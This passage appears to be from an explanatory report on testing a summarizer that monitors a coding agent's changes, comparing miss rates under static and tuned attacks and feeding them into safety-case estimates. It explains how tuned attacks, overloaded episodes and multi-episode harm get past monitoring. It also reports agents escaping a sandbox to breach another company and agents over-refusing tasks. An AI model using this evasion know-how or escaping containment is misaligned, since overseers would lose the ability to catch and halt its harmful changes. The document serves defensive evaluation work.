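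To show how ordinary leaderboards can mislead, Blum and Hardt simulated a participant who submits random guesses at 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess scored far better than chance on those labels, but no better than chance on another 8,000. With k submissions and n labels, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the Ladder's grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3).

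Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition. The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small sets, though. With 200 episodes and ten submissions, the last formula gives an error bound of 23 points before applying its unknown constant. If several teams share the set, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A company with a few hundred episodes should therefore rely mainly on checking results against them only a few times.

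### Why the guarantees don't cover a new attacker

These guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder assume that the sealed data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They protect against a team that learns too much about the data, but not against an attacker who re-tunes after a fix, because re-tuning changes the distribution. If the sealed set held only attacks from the old policy, the repaired summarizer's measured miss rate could be 4%, with a valid error bar, even though the new policy would still succeed 29% of the time.

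The company can recover part of the guarantee by sealing a set of tasks and generating new attacks on them for each look. It re-tunes the attack policy on other tasks, and the policy then writes attacks for the sealed tasks without feedback. Each look tests a summarizer together with a policy, so the counting argument applies to the pair. The argument limits the error in the measured miss rate for that policy on similar tasks, but not for a policy that someone else trained.

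The company should therefore retire the sealed set when the permitted looks are used up, or as soon as a repairer has seen any of its episodes. It should also replace the stored attacks once they no longer resemble what current attackers do, even if nobody has looked at them. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and the latest models because fixed security tests go out of date quickly. Repairers can use retired episodes freely.

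### What repairing known attacks is good for

The drop from 34% to 4% is a real benefit against people who copy attacks. Copying appears to be common even among motivated attackers. In the competition, successes against several models rose sharply at certain points, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. A company should repair its summarizer against any successful attacks that have leaked.

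A repair can also make new attacks more expensive. To measure this, the company compares the miss rate at each budget before and after the fix:

| Queries used for tuning | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 29% |

With the fix, the attacker needs 10,000 queries to reach the miss rate that previously took 1,000. At five minutes per query on one machine, that is about 35 days instead of three and a half. The fix helps most against attackers who can make only a few hundred queries, and reporting only the 29% figure would not show this.

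The speed of repairs also matters. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes using an automated attacker to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals exploit them. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains updated agents continuously, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. This approach doesn't assume that any one repair will last. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that prompt injection isn't a problem developers solve once.

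### Checking for side effects

A summarizer can learn to pass a test by warning about everything. He and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents that receive only one score for a whole task. These agents can learn to stop work or refuse the user whenever the data look suspicious. This defeats the attack but leaves the task unfinished. Training can avoid this. The models that He and colleagues trained with their own method completed harmless tasks nearly as often as undefended models, and OpenAI rewards its defenders both for resisting the attack and for finishing the original task.

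After each fix, the company reruns the harmless episodes, including some with wording similar to the attacks the fix addresses. Suppose readers flag 18 of 400 harmless episodes at the old cutoff, up from 8. The company raises the cutoff until the false-alarm rate is back to 2%, then checks how many harmful episodes readers still flag. If they flagged 120 of 200 before the fix and 118 now, the fix has improved the key-fact score without helping readers catch more harmful episodes.

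If the average summary grows from 120 to 190 words, the extra length could account for the whole improvement, even if every summary stays under the 200-word limit. The company can test this by telling the old version to write about 190 words and tuning a policy against it with the same budget. If that version's miss rate also falls to about 29%, the new instructions helped only by making summaries longer. Longer summaries are also more likely to bury effects, so blind readers should check a fresh sample for this.

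## Turning a miss rate into a safety estimate and reporting it

The company's tuned attacks produce a miss rate of 34%. This figure applies only when the agent attempts harm and succeeds, the change record contains the effect, and the attacker has the knowledge, skill and budget that the company tested. It is not the share of the agent's work that hides harm.

To turn the miss rate into a probability of harm, the company would also need to know how often the agent attempts harm. Suppose it attempts it in one episode in 10,000. At 1,000 episodes a day, that is about 37 attempts a year, and the summarizer would leave out about 12 of them if the attacks were tuned, or one if they were static. If the frequency were one in 100,000, there would be a tenth as many attempts and misses.

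Nobody can yet measure well how often agents attempt harm. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered estimating the probability that a developer loses control of its own coding agents, meaning that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected the idea because there is no established way to break such an event into steps with measurable probabilities, no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, and tests of how inclined models are to cause harm are too immature. The company should therefore report a conditional result, which is how often harm gets past review if the agent attempts it.

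### From capture to reader

A harmful effect gets past review unless the capture layer records it, the summary states it and the reader acts on it:

share that passes = 1 − captured × stated × noticed

The company can take all three rates from its test. To get 200 tuned episodes with the harmful effect in the change record, it discarded four in which the effect occurred but the record didn't show it. The capture rate is therefore 200 in 204, or 98%. The summaries stated 132 of the 200 effects, or 66%. Blind readers flagged 119 of those 132 episodes, so they overlooked about 10% of the stated effects.

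1 − 0.98 × 0.66 × 0.90 = 0.42

Against tuned attacks, 42% of harmful episodes get past review. With the static miss rate of 3%, the result is 14%.

The calculation also shows which stage to improve. Even a perfect summarizer would let 12% of harmful episodes pass, because some harmful actions are never captured and readers overlook others. The summarizer adds less than 3 percentage points to that under static attacks and 30 under tuned ones. A company with only the static result might spend money on training readers, even though most of the harmful actions a tuned attacker gets past review are missing from the summaries.

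The 42% pass rate is also uncertain. Even if the capture and reading rates are exactly right, the confidence interval for the tuned miss rate, 25.7% to 43.5%, gives a pass rate of 34% to 50%.

### Evidence on capture and reading

It may be optimistic to assume a capture rate of 98% and readers who overlook only 10% of stated effects. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring in mid-2026. Many developers don't examine a record of agent actions. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 56% said they inspected the changes in agent-written code, but only 20% said they logged or audited what the agent did.

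Readers may also rely too heavily on the agent's own explanation. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a typical AI company from public documents and traced how information reaches a code reviewer. The reviewer receives the agent's code along with its reasons for the code, so they tend to check whether the code fits the stated intent instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this happens even to careful reviewers, because the explanation shapes their expectations before the review begins. A change summary could have the same effect if the summarizer repeats the agent's reasons.

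Carlucci and colleagues inferred this problem from the structure of the process and didn't observe it in a real company, so they can't say how large it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that could measure it. The paper works through a safety argument for a company called RobotCorp, which hides the agent's explanation during the first review. The supporting evidence would come from comparing reviewers who see the explanation with reviewers who don't. The summarizer's owner could divide its blind readers in the same way. If those who saw the explanation overlooked 25% of stated effects instead of 10%, the share of harmful episodes that pass would rise from 42% to 51%.

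Workload also matters. In the developer survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-written code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Summaries are meant to reduce the reviewing workload, but they help only if someone reads them. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries of internal agent activity a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. Automated filters run first, so the small number doesn't by itself show that review is weak. But if the company's readers opened a random half of their summaries, 71% of harmful episodes would get past them.

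### When one attack defeats several stages

A company can multiply the three rates even if the stages don't fail independently, as long as all three rates come from the same attacks and each is measured only on the episodes that remain after the previous stage. The result can be badly wrong if the company takes its capture rate from a routine software test, its miss rate from a tuned attack, and its reading rate from fresh volunteers.

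Some conditions make every stage worse. In a very busy episode, the capture layer may drop events, a 200-word summary has less room for each one, and the reader has more to skim. If an attacker steers the agent towards such conditions, and the rates fall to 90% for capture, 50% for the summary and 70% for the reader, then 69% of harmful episodes pass, more than any one stage would miss alone.

The company's own test could understate this risk because its attacker wasn't allowed to interfere with capture and practised against automatic ratings of the summaries, not real readers. A better, end-to-end test would tune the attack policy to prevent an investigation by any permitted means, then measure how often it succeeds on held-out tasks. The denominator has to include every episode in which the harmful effect occurred, even if the record doesn't show it.

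People can't read 10,000 summaries during tuning, so a language model would have to read them instead. For the final measurement, people would read the summaries of 200 harmful and 400 harmless episodes, which would take about ten hours at a minute each. The company should still record which stage failed in each episode, because the overall rate doesn't show what to repair.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran an end-to-end test of its expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity through it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. This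 is good evidence that the alerts now work for that incident. But it was a static test, because the agents had not practised against the new system.

### How many harmful episodes pass before the first detection

If the company shuts the agent down the first time a reader catches a harmful effect, the pass rate also determines how many harmful episodes to expect before then. Call the pass rate p, and suppose it is the same for each episode and independent of earlier results. The chance that at least one harmful episode passes before the first detection is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The expected number is the sum of these chances:

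p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

| Queries used for tuning | Miss rate | Harmful episodes that pass | Expected number before the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 14% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 37% | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 34% | 42% | 0.72 |

The expected number rises steeply as review gets weaker, though even the last row may look tolerable. It is 9 when 90% of harmful episodes pass and 99 when 99% do.

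The formula also underestimates the number of misses if some attackers have found a better approach than others and keep using it. Suppose half of them use an approach that passes 74% of the time and the other half use one that passes 10% of the time. The average pass rate is still 42%, but the expected number of misses before the first detection is about 1.5, twice the figure in the table.

Another assumption is that detection stops the agent immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's target for its own monitoring is to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that finishes an episode every five minutes could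 complete 12 more in the hour these two steps can take, which makes the 0.72 almost irrelevant.

The response can be faster. When a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Most of the delay therefore comes before the order. The company should measure the whole time from harmful effect to shutdown and add the episodes the agent could complete in that time.

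When shutting down the agent can't undo the harm, such as after it sends customer records to an outsider, the chance that the first attempt passes is more useful to the company than a count before shutdown. This chance should be calculated for critical effects alone. If the tuned attacks caused 12 misses among the 20 critical effects, and the capture and reading rates stayed the same, 65% of critical episodes would pass.

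### What a safety case needs from the test

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. Anthropic has suggested that the conclusion of an AI safety case should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe, though it thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

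In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. The guidelines apply to training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, so they bear on the company's coding agent only by analogy. They recommend live monitoring with high recall (catching a large share of misaligned actions), tamper-proof storage for agent transcripts, and repeated attempts to break the isolation around models in training.

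Recall is one minus the miss rate, so it depends just as much on the attacks used to measure it. The company's summarizer has a recall of 97% on static attacks and 66% on tuned ones. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists backtesting and worst-case stress tests among the other evidence that OpenAI wants. A tuned attack is much closer to a worst-case stress test than to backtesting, which is a static test on past incidents. OpenAI also asks for recorded dissents and an account of the remaining risk. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

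From its current results, the company can claim only that a reader will investigate about 58% of the time (interval roughly 50% to 66%) when the agent attempts harm and the attacker is as strong as the one tested. A check with that rate is useful as one layer of protection, but the company can't claim that harmful changes rarely get through.

Other safeguards can strengthen the safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and assesses at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. Suppose a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach, blocks 90% of harmful attempts. If it also blocks 90% of the 42% that get past review, then 10% × 42%, or about 4%, get past both protections. If it blocks only half of those, the share is 21%. Testing both protections together would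 show which estimate is closer.

### The strongest attack or a realistic one

Safety evaluators could reasonably disagree about which miss rate the company should use. Some might base the safety case on the strongest attack anyone has found, because the next attacker may do as well. Others might base it on the attackers the company is likely to face, because the company needs a forecast to decide on staffing and spending.

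The RobotCorp argument cautiously assumes an adversary who writes code at least as well as the best reviewer, has read the codebase, its history and the whole review process, and can spread an attack over any number of code changes. Its tests would use planted attacks spread over two to five changes, with results reported by number of changes. The company assumes a weaker attacker, who causes each harmful effect within a single episode, so the 34% doesn't cover harm that looks innocent in every summary and emerges only from several episodes together.

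Even the miss rate under the strongest attack found isn't a true upper bound, because a real attacker may be better than the testers. It can also overstate the danger if the test gives the attacker information that outsiders couldn't get.

Using only the miss rate under the strongest attack can lead to a bad choice between summarizers. Suppose summarizer A misses 3% of harmful effects under static attacks and 34% under tuned ones, while summarizer B misses 12% and 30%. A company using only the tuned rates would choose B. But A misses fewer effects overall unless more than about 69% of harmful episodes come from tuned attackers. If only 5% do, A misses 4.6% of effects and B misses 12.9%.

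The weakness of a realistic forecast is that it relies on that 5%, which nobody has measured. If static attacks stop succeeding, more attackers have a reason to tune theirs, and once one person publishes a tuned attack, others can use it. A forecast based on last year's incidents can therefore become much too low within days. An average also hides the few skilled attackers who may cause most of the serious harm.

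Which attacker to assume should depend on the decision being made. The company should assume the strongest attack when deciding whether to give the agent access to customer data or remove another safeguard, because a mistake there could be hard to reverse. It can assume a realistic attacker when deciding how many readers to hire, provided it states the attacker's assumed budget and shows how the answer changes at other budgets. If both assumptions lead to the same decision, the company doesn't need to settle which attacker is more likely.

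### A one-page report

The company can fit its main results on one page. The entries below use the running example, with invented details where the example has none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Agent model 3.1; summarizer model 2.0, prompt 7, event filter 4; capture probes 1.9 |
| Testers | Company staff, with separate people for attack and repair; no outside check |
| Test set | 50 held-out tasks; 200 harmful and 400 harmless episodes; summaries of at most 200 words |
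| Threat model | The attacker has the prompt, the filter rules, and the summaries and scores from tuning tasks; one attempt per held-out episode, without feedback |
| Excluded | Tampering with capture, the record or the summarizer; abandoning the task; harm spread over several episodes |
| Static miss rate | 3% (6 of 200); 95% interval 1.1% to 8.3% |
| Tuned miss rate | 34% (68 of 200); 95% interval 25.7% to 43.5% |
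| Gap | 31 points; 95% interval 21 to 41 |
| Budget curve | 3% with no queries, 15% with 100, 29% with 1,000, 34% with 10,000 |
| Best of ten attempts | Static 9%; tuned 52% |
| Severity, tuned attacks | Critical 12 of 20; serious 29 of 80; minor 27 of 100 |
| Severity, static attacks | Critical 6 of 20; serious 0 of 80; minor 0 of 100 |
| False alarms | 2% (8 of 400 harmless episodes) |
| Judge checks | A person confirmed all 74 misses and found no others in a random 50 of the 132 tuned summaries that passed |
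| Attacker checks | The search found both planted blind spots; only one tuning run, so the variation between runs is unknown |
| Whole review process | 42% of harmful episodes pass under tuned attacks and 14% under static ones, calculated from separate stages |
| Sealed-set use | Opened for one round of measurement after the company had fixed all versions; now retired |
| Withheld | Successful attacks, the exact prompt and the blind-spot conditions |
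| Void if | The agent model, summarizer, capture layer or type of work changes; someone finds a stronger attack; or six months pass |

The severity rows deserve as much attention as the overall rates because the tuned attacks hid 60% of critical effects. The interval for that figure is 39% to 78% if each critical effect came from a different task.

The judge check found no misses in 50 of the 132 summaries, but the rest could still contain up to six, at 95% confidence. Six more would raise the tuned miss rate to 37%. Reading all 132 would remove this doubt and take only about two hours, so the company should do it before relying on the result.

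Two METR publications show how to disclose who influenced a text and what it leaves out. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the dates of its assessment window and states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The summarizer's owner could make a similar statement about the attacks and prompt that it withholds.

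An outside auditor could check that statement. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing combined or redacted figures while giving a designated auditor the full operational data in confidence. The auditor could then rerun some of the 68 successful attacks and confirm the misses without making the attacks public.

### When the result expires

A company that replaces the agent's model needs to repeat the whole test, even if the summarizer stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight, while its monitors remain calibrated to the old one. The new agent may use different commands for the same task and produce a different kind of change record. It may also be better at hiding harm than any attacker in the test.

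Other changes affect only part of the result:

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New summarizer model, prompt, event filter or word limit | Static and newly tuned miss rates, false alarms and readers' results |
| New capture tool or operating-system kernel | Capture rate, and the miss rates if the content of the record changes |
| Longer or different tasks | All rates, on tasks that resemble the new work |
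| New readers or a much heavier workload | False alarms and the share of stated effects that readers overlook |
| Discovery of a stronger attack | Tuned miss rate and everything calculated from it |

The company should record exact model versions, because a supplier may update a model without changing its name.

Review can also deteriorate without any single event that would void the result. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that never found anything, and the number of code changes grows while review requirements stay the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin for error. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, reviewers' workload, and the number and age of exceptions. The six-month limit in the company's report is a precaution against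 this drift, though the evidence doesn't show that six months is the right interval.

Checking a random sample of live episodes also helps, but the sample may include too few harmful ones to measure a miss rate. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automated screen for further review, to find what the screen missed. The summarizer's owner could do the same by having someone read the full change record for 5% of the episodes that readers didn't flag. If the agent attempts harm in one episode in 10,000 and 42% of attempts pass, about 15 harmful episodes a year get through, and the sample would include fewer than one of them a year.

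To detect drift sooner, the company could add summaries of planted harmful episodes to the readers' ordinary queue. Adding ten a week, each clearly stating the harmful effect, would give 100 results in ten weeks. That is enough to notice if readers who used to overlook 10% of stated effects now overlook 25%. It also measures readers during normal work instead of in a test they know about.
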